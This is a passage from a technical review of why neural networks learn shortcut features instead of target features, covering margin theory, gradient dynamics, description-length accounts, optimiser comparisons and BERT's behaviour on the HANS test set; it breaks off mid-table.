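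When the digits were removed and only the colour remained, both networks scored 9.4%. The penalised network had therefore learned the colour shortcut too, but it was less confident in predicting from colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers tuned the training settings on the test images, as is usual for this task. In addition, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, which makes colour a better predictor of the training labels than shape. The ordinary network's choice of colour is therefore not purely a preference for the easy feature.

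Starvation is also incomplete when the shortcut has exceptions. Suppose a network classifies birds by the background alone, with a margin of 5 on matched photographs and −5 on mismatched ones. Waterbirds has nineteen matched photographs for every mismatched one. Together, the nineteen contribute 19 × 0.007, or about 0.13, to the gradient, while the mismatched one contributes 0.99. The exceptions therefore dominate the gradient, which should push the network to use the bird itself. Networks often fail to learn this, and that failure needs a separate explanation.

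### Why long training does not correct the choice

Cross-entropy loss continues to fall as the outputs grow, even after the model classifies every training example correctly. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on a linear classifier gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights of any that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

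A maximum-margin classifier has no obvious reason to use a shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with data that have only two inputs, one that always equals the label and one that usually agrees with it. The maximum-margin classifier for these data puts no weight on the second input, however strongly that input correlates with the label.

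Real target features are not a single clean number. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the classes grow as the training set grows. They suspect that larger samples contain more unusual examples. A classifier can then save weight by using the shortcut for the majority and the target feature only for the few exceptions. Let *r* be the size of the weights that the exceptions need on their own, divided by the size that the whole training set needs. For a shortcut with the values 1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that

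shortcut weight ≥ 1 − 2√*r*.

If *r* is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then changes the output by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. If fitting the exceptions requires weights as large as fitting the full training set, a matching upper bound shows that the shortcut's weight is zero.

A second problem arises even for the two-input data, because training always stops after a finite time. At the start all examples have about the same loss, so the first step moves the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the shortcut's predictivity. At 95% this is 0.9, almost as much as the 1.0 for the perfectly predictive target feature. Later steps reduce the shortcut's influence relative to the target feature's, but the gradients are small by then, so this ratio falls only as 1/ln *t*. Training for 1,000,000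 units of time instead of 1,000 halves the ratio, and halving it again takes 1,000,000,000,000 units.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether this slow correction affects neural networks by building a dataset in which every image appeared once with a shortcut that matched its label and once with a shortcut that did not. They duplicated the matched images until there were ten for every mismatched one. Copying an image does not move the maximum-margin boundary, so any difference had to come from how training proceeded. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

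Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, help to explain why exceptions fail to teach the target feature. Each of their examples has 300 inputs:

- a shortcut that equals 10 or −10 and agrees with the label 90% of the time
- a target feature that equals 1 or −1 and always agrees with the label
- 298 inputs of random noise.

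They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 of these examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% where the shortcut was wrong.

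The shortcut needs only a small weight because of its scale. A weight of 0.1 on it produces as large a margin as a weight of 1 on the target feature. About 100 training examples are exceptions to the shortcut, and the classifier fits them through their noise. With 298 noise inputs, each example's noise is almost unrelated to any other's, so weights that match an exception's noise can raise its margin a lot with little effect on the other examples. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the target feature if the shortcut's scale is large enough, exceptions are few and noise inputs are numerous. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

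Both this effect and the slow correction that Nagarajan and colleagues describe probably contribute to the experiment's result. Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier so slowly that some of the reliance on the easy feature after 50,000 passes may be left over from early training.

For nonlinear networks, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a result close to what Shah and colleagues found on the slab data. Their data has one input that a single cut can separate and any number of others that need a nonlinear boundary, all independent of one another given the label. If training of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, the final network uses only the linear input. The theorem doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting values, so it covers networks that learn new internal features.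 The cause is again the margin, because the final network has the largest margin possible for weights of a fixed total size.

### Shortcuts when the margin is under control

If shortcut learning happens because training favours large margins, training for equal margins should prevent it. Puli and colleagues proved that, in their linear data, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must use only the target feature, provided that it has fewer weights than there are examples. They also designed loss functions that penalise margins above a threshold, and these reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks.

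Lim and colleagues showed in February 2026 that a preference for large margins cannot fully explain why networks learn shortcuts. As Pezeshki and colleagues' output penalty becomes extremely strong, the relative weights of the features in a linear network approach those of a network trained with squared error. Squared error can also favour shortcuts, even though it doesn't favour large margins.

Their formulas are simple when the clusters in the data have centres at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster contains a share *π* of the examples and the variance within every cluster is *σ*², then

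eigenvalue = *σ*² + *π*  and  final weight = *π*/(*σ*² + *π*).

The table gives the results of these formulas for four clusters that resemble the Waterbirds groups, with the two kinds of bird equally common. Each matched cluster holds 47.5% of the examples and each mismatched cluster holds 2.5%.

| Variance within clusters | Eigenvalue, matched | Eigenvalue, mismatched | Final weight, matched | Final weight, mismatched |
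|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.026 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

When the examples in each cluster are nearly identical, the network learns the matched directions about 18 times as fast as the others but ends up weighting all four almost equally. With more variation, the difference in speed is smaller, but the matched directions end up with 2.7 times the weight of the others. So a network does not always end up relying on the features it learns quickly. Lim and colleagues found the same effect of variance in a two-layer nonlinear network. Real photographs are probably harder than the cases in the table, because a waterbird on land looks similar to a landbird on land and the centres of those clusters are close together.

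The two theorems about margins are compatible because they concern different data. In the data of Puli and colleagues, the target feature equals the label exactly, so a classifier can give all examples the same margin by using that feature alone. In the clustered data, every direction is noisy and equal margins are impossible, so minimising squared error produces a compromise that favours the common groups. Photographs of birds are more like the clustered data because birds vary in pose, size and species. The experiments show that limiting the margin can still help, but it doesn't remove every reason for a classifier to use the background.

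Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no bias towards more available features, but variance limits this result too, because the proof assumes very little variation within each class, as in the first row of the table. Under the same assumption, and using a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel, they found that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

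### Imbalance between matched and mismatched examples

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, June 2026) gives a condition for when the shortcut dominates early training. It treats the network as the sum of two parts, one that takes only the target feature as input and one that takes only the shortcut. The kernels of these parts have strengths *β_c* and *β_s*, respectively, and the shortcut matches the label in a fraction *α* of examples.

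Every example pushes the first part in the right direction, so its output initially grows at the rate *β_c*/2. The second part receives conflicting pushes. A share *α* of the examples strengthens the link between the shortcut and the label, while the remaining 1 − *α* weakens it, which leaves *α* − (1 − *α*) = 2*α* − 1. The initial rate is then *β_s*(2*α* − 1)/2, and the shortcut grows faster if

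*β_s*(2*α* − 1) > *β_c*.

| Agreement rate *α* | 2*α* − 1 | How many times stronger the shortcut must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

At the Waterbirds agreement rate of 95%, a shortcut needs to be only slightly stronger than the target feature to be learned faster. With *β_c* = 1 and *β_s* = 2, the rates are 0.5 for the target feature and 0.9 for the shortcut. On matched examples the two rates add, and the margin grows at 1.4. On mismatched examples the shortcut's rate is subtracted, and the margin changes at −0.4, so the network initially gets worse on them. At an agreement rate of 70%, the shortcut's rate drops to 0.4, and the network improves on mismatched examples from the start, though slowly.

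Fazla and Hashemi observed a similar difference in speed on Waterbirds. They separated the birds from their backgrounds and recorded a ResNet-50's outputs for each during training. For landbirds on land, the output for the background alone settled much sooner than the output for the bird alone.

They also tested the condition on a linear model with two inputs, *β_c* times the label and *β_s* times the shortcut, and report that the model's behaviour changes where the condition predicts. The test is loose because multiplying an input by *β* multiplies its kernel strength by *β*². By the theorem's measure, a shortcut that agrees with the label 75% of the time dominates the start of training in this model once its scale is about 1.4 times the target feature's, rather than twice.

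The theorem covers only a short period at the start of training. As the network does worse on the mismatched examples, their share of the gradient rises, and the network may recover. The proof also assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, whereas an ordinary network processes bird and background with the same weights.

### What the architecture favours before training

The causes described so far depend on the loss, the data or the course of training. Another possible cause is that most settings of a network's weights already correspond to simple functions, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found when they drew random weights for a small network. If so, many procedures that search the possible weights for a good fit will tend to find a simple function, even without gradients.

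*Neural Redshift* (2024) describes how Valle Pérez and colleagues, and Mingard and colleagues, developed this into an account of training. They treated the probability of drawing a function at random as a prior, meaning its probability before any data arrive. They then presented preliminary evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, which uses small batches of examples, finds functions with probabilities roughly proportional to this prior. If that holds generally, simplicity bias would come mainly from the architecture and less from the optimiser.

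*Neural Redshift* proposes that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, visible in networks with random weights, so one design may favour simple functions and another more complicated ones. The work on convergence rates at different frequencies gives a clear example of how design affects what is easy to learn. Two-layer networks without a constant term in each unit cannot represent functions with odd frequencies, including some that vary slowly and seem simple.

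This account fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that the features easiest to decode from an untrained image network were the ones it later favoured. But their experiment can't easily separate a preference present before training from a difference in learning speed, because in a very wide network the architecture determines the initial kernel, which in turn determines how fast the error shrinks in each direction. The two accounts differ more clearly on the effect of changing the optimiser or the loss, which should be small if the prior determines the outcome. Yet the output penalty on Colored MNIST made a large difference, so the architecture is probably one influence among several.

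### Transformers

Language models use transformers, networks whose attention layers combine information from different tokens (words or pieces of words). One measure of the complexity of a function on tokens is its degree, the number of tokens that interact at once. A classifier that adds up a score for each word has degree one, while a rule about pairs of words, such as "not" followed by "good", has degree two. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Rende and colleagues as the first evidence that transformers learn low-degree interactions before high-degree ones.

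A model that prefers low-degree functions also prefers functions that are insensitive to single tokens. When the input is a sequence of ones and zeros and the answer is yes or no, a function of degree *k* has, on average, at most *k* digits that would change the answer if flipped individually, however long the sequence is. The parity function, which is true when the number of ones is odd, is at the other extreme. Its degree equals the length of the sequence, and flipping any digit reverses the answer. On a task where one small word decides the label, a transformer with this preference would learn slowly from that word if many other words also predicted the answer.

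Gangavarapu and colleagues analysed how a simplified attention model learns. The model receives pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear rule, followed by a new input, and must predict the missing output. It has several attention heads, which each combine tokens in their own way, but it lacks the softmax function that normally sets how much weight each token gets. The heads become active one at a time, and each learns the strongest direction of variation in the inputs that earlier heads have not learned. As a result, the loss stays level, drops suddenly and then levels off again.

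Early in this process, the size *v* of an active head grows according to

*τ* d*v*/d*t* = *λ*²*v*²,

where *λ* is the strength of the direction and *τ* sets the time scale. From the same small starting value, a direction with half the strength takes four times as long to learn. In the kernel formula for very wide networks, the time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so half the eigenvalue means only twice the time. Attention may therefore put weak features at a greater disadvantage, although the two models measure strength on different objects.

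### How far the proofs reach

The proofs cover a narrower range of networks than the experiments.

| Cause | What the proofs cover | Where experiments agree |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Extremely wide networks whose weights barely move | Image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| Gradient starvation | The same kind of network, with two labels and two features | Small networks on points in a plane; Colored MNIST |
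| Large margins | Linear classifiers; infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer | Fully connected networks and ResNets on modified images |
| Common groups outweigh rare ones | Linear networks on clustered data | A two-layer ReLU network; ResNet-18 |
| Imbalance at the start | Extremely wide networks with separate parts for each feature | ResNet-50 on Waterbirds |
| Architectural prior | No proof discussed here; the evidence comes from sampling | Small networks with random weights |
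| Strong directions first in attention | Early training of attention without softmax | Transformers that learn low-degree interactions first |

None of these proofs covers the training of a full transformer with many layers. The assumption that weights barely move is especially doubtful for large models, because it means the network cannot learn new internal features. Morwani and colleagues avoid that assumption but study only networks with one hidden layer, because theorists do not yet understand the training of deeper networks well enough to extend the proof. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on realistic tasks to also fail in ways their analysis does not cover.

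Most of the theorems also assume random starting weights, which pretrained models do not have. The results on maximum-margin linear classifiers are an exception, because they describe where long training ends up from any starting point. They apply when someone trains only a linear output layer on a pretrained model's fixed representation, as long as that representation meets the conditions on the data. Applying these explanations to fine-tuning that changes all the weights of a language model is still extrapolation.

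## How the amount of data changes the choice, and when simplicity helps

A network can learn a shortcut from a small training set but the target feature from a larger one. Each new exception to the shortcut adds to the loss of a network that relies on it, while the target feature gets no harder to describe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a calculation that predicts when a network will switch from one feature to another.

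### Counting the cost in bits

Suppose two people have the same images but only one has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. She first sends a model that predicts labels from images, then the extra information the receiver needs to recover the actual labels. A label to which the model gives probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits to send, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.07 bits at 95% and 4.3 bits at 5%. A detailed model takes many bits to send but can reduce the number of bits needed for the labels.

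If the images don't fully determine the labels, part of the cost per label is unavoidable and the same for every model. Without that part, the cost of using a model on *N* training examples is

cost = *L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the model's description length and *D* is the average number of excess bits per label. Marty and colleagues treat a neural network as if training picked the model with the lowest cost. The target feature is then the better choice when

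*L*(target) + *N* × *D*(target) < *L*(shortcut) + *N* × *D*(shortcut),

which means that *N* must be larger than

crossover size = (*L*(target) − *L*(shortcut)) / (*D*(shortcut) − *D*(target)).

If the target feature takes 4,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per example, the crossover comes at 4,000/0.2 = 20,000 examples.

The crossover to the target feature takes less data if the shortcut is less reliable, for example because the training data come from more varied sources. If the target feature saves 0.4 bits per example, 10,000 examples are enough. But if the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the target feature does, adding more data of the same kind never leads to a crossover. This is the case in Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the noisy labels better than shape does.

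The formula also gives a rough estimate for Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. If the two kinds of bird were equally common, a model that used only the background would need about 0.29 bits per label, while one that recognised the bird perfectly would need none. Recognising the bird would therefore save about 1,370 bits over the 4,795 training images. The background model still has the shorter total description if recognising the bird adds more than that to the description of the model.

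### Too little data and too much

When data are scarce, the model's fixed description length *L* matters most. The model with the shortest total description may be a shortcut or, with very few examples, a memorised list of the training labels. Marty and colleagues call memorisation the rational solution in that case, because describing a general rule would take more bits than the rule would save.

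When data are plentiful, *D* matters most, and the favoured model is the one that predicts best, however complicated it is. That model may use more than the target feature. Suppose the data come from several environments, such as hospitals, and the target feature predicts the label imperfectly. A model that identifies each image's environment and adjusts its prediction accordingly may do better on the training distribution but fail in a new environment. The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals used a cue of this kind.

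The table extends the invented example. The shortcut has *L* = 1,000 and *D* = 0.25, the target feature has *L* = 5,000 and *D* = 0.05, and the model that uses the environment has *L* = 15,000 and *D* = 0.

| Training examples | Shortcut, total bits | Target feature, total bits | Environment cue, total bits | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,250 | 5,250 | 15,000 | Shortcut |
| 20,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | Shortcut or target |
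| 100,000 | 26,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | Target |
| 200,000 | 51,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | Target or environment |
| 500,000 | 126,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | Environment |

With between 20,000 and 200,000 examples, the target feature gives the shortest total description. A simpler environment cue would narrow this range. If the cue took fewer than 6,000 bits to describe, the range would disappear, and the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the environment cue as the amount of data grew.

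Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes keep a model from relying on complicated cues, because they are too complex to be worth learning from so little data. To use this deliberately, a developer would need to know roughly how much data is too much, and would have to give up whatever else the model might learn from the extra data.

Pretraining may lower both limits. A pretrained network already contains information about objects and shapes, so it may need fewer additional bits for the target feature. Marty and colleagues suggest this as a reason why pretraining helps. If pretraining cut the difference in the example from 4,000 bits to 500, the lower limit would fall from 20,000 examples to 2,500. But pretraining could also reduce the number of bits needed for environment cues, which would lower the upper limit.

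### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on handwritten digits. The network has to decide whether a digit is at least 5. Each image belongs to one of two environments and can carry three features:

- **Shape** is the target feature.
- **Colour** depends on both the label and the environment. In one environment low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed.
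- **A watermark** fills the rightmost column of pixels with a pattern from a bank that belongs to the environment.

In the first experiment, there was no watermark and three quarters of the images came from one environment. Colour therefore gave the right label 75% of the time, while shape always did. In the second, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network that used only shape to 85% accuracy. Each environment had its own 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 could identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour without error.

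To predict the crossovers, Marty and colleagues had to estimate the description length of each feature. They used prequential coding, in which the sender and the receiver train identical networks on the labels sent so far and use those networks to compress the next batch. The sender never transmits the model. The model's description length is the number of extra bits used because the network was still learning. Suppose the first 100 labels each take 0.8 bits more than they would with the fully trained network, the next 900 each take 0.4 more, and the next 9,000 each take 0.1 more. The description length is then 80 + 360 + 900 = 1,340 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

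The researchers made these estimates on data in which they had shuffled every feature except one. They then trained new networks on the full data, using training sets of many sizes, and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. They recorded a switch at the training set size where shuffling the second feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the first.

The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to shape sooner when colour was noisier, and stayed with shape longer when there were more watermarks to memorise. In the second experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then declined. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Near the crossover they used both features, much as Hermann and Lampinen's networks did on lists of ones and zeros.

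### What the compression account leaves out

The account assumes that training finds the model that minimises the formula's total, but gradient descent does not search for that model, and its result also depends on factors the formula leaves out, such as the length of training. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues did much better on its worst group after full training than after one pass through the data, but the formula makes the same prediction for both because *N* counts examples, not training steps. Marty and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks until they stopped improving.

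The model cost is also uncertain. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a model in general, so researchers have to estimate *L*, and here they did so by training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The high correlation therefore means that the number of examples a network needs to learn each feature alone is a good guide to which feature it will use when both are present, but making that prediction still requires training networks.

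The method also requires knowing the competing features in advance and being able to shuffle each one. Every point on the learning curve requires training a network from scratch, and because this takes so much computation, Marty and colleagues tested only small fully connected networks. Their candidate models also use separate features. In realistic tasks many features are partly predictive, so the model with the shortest total description may use a mixture of them, and there may be no single crossover.

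### Why a learner needs some simplicity bias

The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description, so there are about 2^*K* functions of complexity *K*. Nearly all the functions that fit a training set are therefore very complex, and a learner with no preference among them would almost always pick a complex one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that networks avoid this because they favour functions in proportion to 2^(−*K*), which cancels the growth in the number of functions. A much stronger preference would make complex functions hard to find even when a task requires one.

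Simplicity bias can also help when a shortcut is present. In the watermark experiment, for example, the target feature was simpler than the cue that eventually displaced it. Comparisons of optimisers provide other examples.

### Optimisers that weaken the bias

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes its largest steps in the directions where the gradient is strongest. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with weak gradients can move about as far as the others. Muon evens out whole directions instead. It decomposes the gradient of a weight matrix into *U S V*ᵀ, where *S* contains the strengths of the separate directions, and drops *S* from the update:

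*W*(new) = *W*(old) − *η U V*ᵀ.

Experiments in *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggested that both alternatives were safer than SGD when the data contain a shortcut. The researchers put a coloured patch in the corner of handwritten digits and swapped the colours at test time. A small network reached 86% accuracy when trained with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. They also used the pictures that place a digit above a vehicle, where the digit gave the right label 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD, so both networks still relied mostly on the digit. But the Adam network had learned more about the vehicles. After the researchers retrained its last layer on balanced data, its worst-group accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 71.0% for SGD.

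*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified Muon on a linear model. In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. The paper's formulas give a weight of 0.33 for the rarest class when gradient descent has raised the weight for the most common class to 0.62. Simplified Muon brings both weights to 0.62 at the same time. The two methods eventually reach the same solution in this model, so Muon's advantage depends on stopping early.

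The same researchers also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge how pairs of sentences are related, and a ResNet-50 to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs. Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on both tasks. Adam did better than Muon on the sentence task and about as well on the photograph task.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that SGD can be a better choice than Muon. They trained networks on handwritten digits, each with one added pixel whose position revealed the label, and tested them on digits without the pixel. SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. They found a similar reversal when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel and its position in the test images matched the wrong digit. Adam could also do worse than SGD.

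A linear classifier can easily use the pixel, so the pixel is the simpler feature by Shah and colleagues' count of linear pieces. But a faint pixel accounts for little of the variation among the images, and SGD learns the digit's shape first. SGD is biased towards the dominant feature, which here is the target. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on a feature when it is amplified. The practical benefit may be smaller than the comparison suggests, because Dragutinović and colleagues scored each optimiser by its best accuracy at any point in training, and a developer without pixel-free images to test on would not know when to stop training.

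Learning one thing at a time may also help a network find structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output on only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With SGD it gave correct answers for all 49, but with simplified Muon it did well only on the pairings it had seen. Under SGD, an internal pathway that many pairings share receives updates from all of them, so it grows fastest, but Muon's equal steps remove that advantage.

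The researchers found a similar difference in a small transformer that continued sequences counting around a circle of eight numbers. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD network could also count in steps of −2, while the Muon and Adam networks could not. This result is fragile, because SGD also failed when the researchers used cross-entropy loss, or added either layer normalisation or the fully connected layers that most transformers contain. It is therefore weak evidence about language models, even though some of them, including DeepSeek-V4, were trained with Muon.

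In the compression account, a feature's description length depends on the learner, so the crossover could differ between optimisers. Marty and colleagues used only AdamW, and the crossover sizes they measured may not hold for SGD or Muon.

### How much bias a task needs

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by changing the activation function. An outer training loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data, while an inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with it. For classifying small images, the resulting functions were hardly better than the standard ReLU and could look very similar to GeLU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU.

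Learned activation functions helped more on other tasks. When networks had to output an image's class as a single number, a learned function raised accuracy from 42.9% to 54.1% on photographs of house numbers and from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10. Learned functions also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees across 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. With learned functions, networks learned modular addition about ten times as fast. On the image task, the more accurate networks computed less smooth functions, which suggests that ReLU's simplicity bias had been too strong for that task.

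Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that combined a digit with a CIFAR-10 picture, both of which predicted the label. A ReLU network used the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the picture was informative. An activation function learned for the pictures made the network rely more on them. However, learning this function required validation images in which the digit was uninformative. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the digit.

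Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested larger models from the CLIP family, which learn to match images with captions. They treated a model as having a stronger simplicity bias if it was more sensitive to coarse patterns relative to fine detail. They changed this bias by smoothing the activation functions of two ResNets and rescaling the normalisation layers of a vision transformer, then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of animals. The scores below are averages over in-distribution and out-of-distribution test sets, using accuracy for CIFAR-10 and F1, which combines precision and recall, for iWildCam.

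| Model | CIFAR-10, original and best | Best change in bias | iWildCam, original and best | Best change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.7, 92.1 | Stronger | 34.9, 36.6 | Slightly stronger |
| ResNet-101 | 91.8, 92.7 | Stronger | 35.9, 39.5 | Slightly stronger |
| Vision transformer | 93.7, 94.0 | Slightly stronger | 35.3, 36.7 | Slightly weaker |

The best degree of bias seems to depend on both the task and the model, but the differences are small and not always consistent. On iWildCam, the ResNet-50's best setting raised its in-distribution score from 42.5 to 46.2 but slightly lowered its out-of-distribution score, from 27.4 to 27.0. The transformer's out-of-distribution score rose from 24.7 to 26.6 whether the bias was made slightly stronger or slightly weaker. These tests do not isolate a shortcut, so they are better evidence of the effects of ordinary changes in the data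 than of which feature a model uses.

The effect on accuracy under deliberate attack was larger. Chang and colleagues used the model's own gradients to alter images so that it would misclassify them. Under one standard attack, the ResNet-50 classified 41.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with its original bias, but only 26.6% with the stronger bias that had been best for ordinary images. Weakening the transformer's bias raised its accuracy under the same attack from 21.7% to 32.5% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 0.4 percentage points.

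## Which features a fine-tuned language model uses

A pretrained language model can detect many features of a sentence before fine-tuning, but it does not always use them afterwards. Probes trained on the representations of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, can recover semantic roles (who did what to whom) with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on a standard task, BERT judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* to ask why a model would prefer a weak feature when its representations contain a stronger one that fits the training data.

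### The HANS test set

The task is natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it or leaves the matter open. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 such pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on it rely on three shortcuts:

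- **Lexical overlap** treats a hypothesis as true if all its words appear in the premise. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence** treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as true. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent** treats any complete grammatical unit of the premise as true. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

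Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it, and all three usually work on MNLI.

| Shortcut | MNLI pairs where it is right | MNLI pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

A model also learns less from the 261 exceptions than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can handle them with a separate rule about words like "not". Under the compression account, a model that could tell which of the 2,419 overlapping pairs were exceptions would save about 1,200 bits over the whole training set, or about 700 if a negation rule had already handled the 133. Understanding grammar would help with other pairs too, but MNLI clearly penalises this shortcut only slightly.

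McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set, HANS, in which the shortcuts fail half the time. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where the premise entails the hypothesis and five where it does not, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns that could plausibly be either the subject or the object of the verbs, so that a model could not infer the answer from how plausible the hypothesis was. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

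"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested BERT and three older models. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN uses a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment (three shortcuts) | Non-entailment, lexical overlap | Non-entailment, subsequence | Non-entailment, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97% to 100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
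| ESIM | 77% | 98% to 100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93% to 96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% to 99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT's group gap was 79 percentage points for lexical overlap and 95 for subsequences. But BERT did not follow a pure overlap rule, since it got 39% right on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It got none right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

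HANS is harder than MNLI for people as well. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, and three linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers were about as accurate on entailment (75%) as on non-entailment (77%), so their errors do not appear to come from an overlap shortcut.

To test whether the models were unable to learn the target feature or the training data just didn't require it, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data. For lexical overlap, this raised the counter-example rate, the share of training examples in which the shortcut feature is present and the target feature is absent, from 0.07% to about 3.6%. After training on this data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS.

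BERT could have got that score by memorising templates, so they also withheld some templates from training and tested on those. BERT still got every subject-object swap right. But the extra data had taught it a new shortcut. It got 0% on passive sentences that did entail the hypothesis, probably because the only passives left in the added data were non-entailment cases. On comparisons from another dataset, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

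### Description length as a probe

Two features can both be present in a representation but differ greatly in how easy they are to find. A probe's accuracy can hide this difference, as Voita and Titov (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to identify each word's part of speech, then trained the same probes to predict a fixed tag chosen at random for each word. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones.

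Voita and Titov measured description length instead, using the prequential coding that Marty and colleagues later applied to handwritten digits. Here the sender and the receiver both have the language model's representations of the sentences, and before each new block they retrain a probe on the labels sent so far. No trained probe exists for the first block, so it takes log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels. The description length is the total number of bits:

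*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels in block *i* + 1),

where *t*₁ is the size of the first block and *pᵢ* is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first *i* blocks. In their experiments each block was about as large as all the earlier ones together.

In an invented example, 1,000 sentences each have one of two labels. The shortcut is whether a sentence contains the word "often", and the target is whether the verb agrees with its subject.

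| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Shortcut, bits per label | Shortcut, bits | Target, bits per label | Target, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.95 | 95 |
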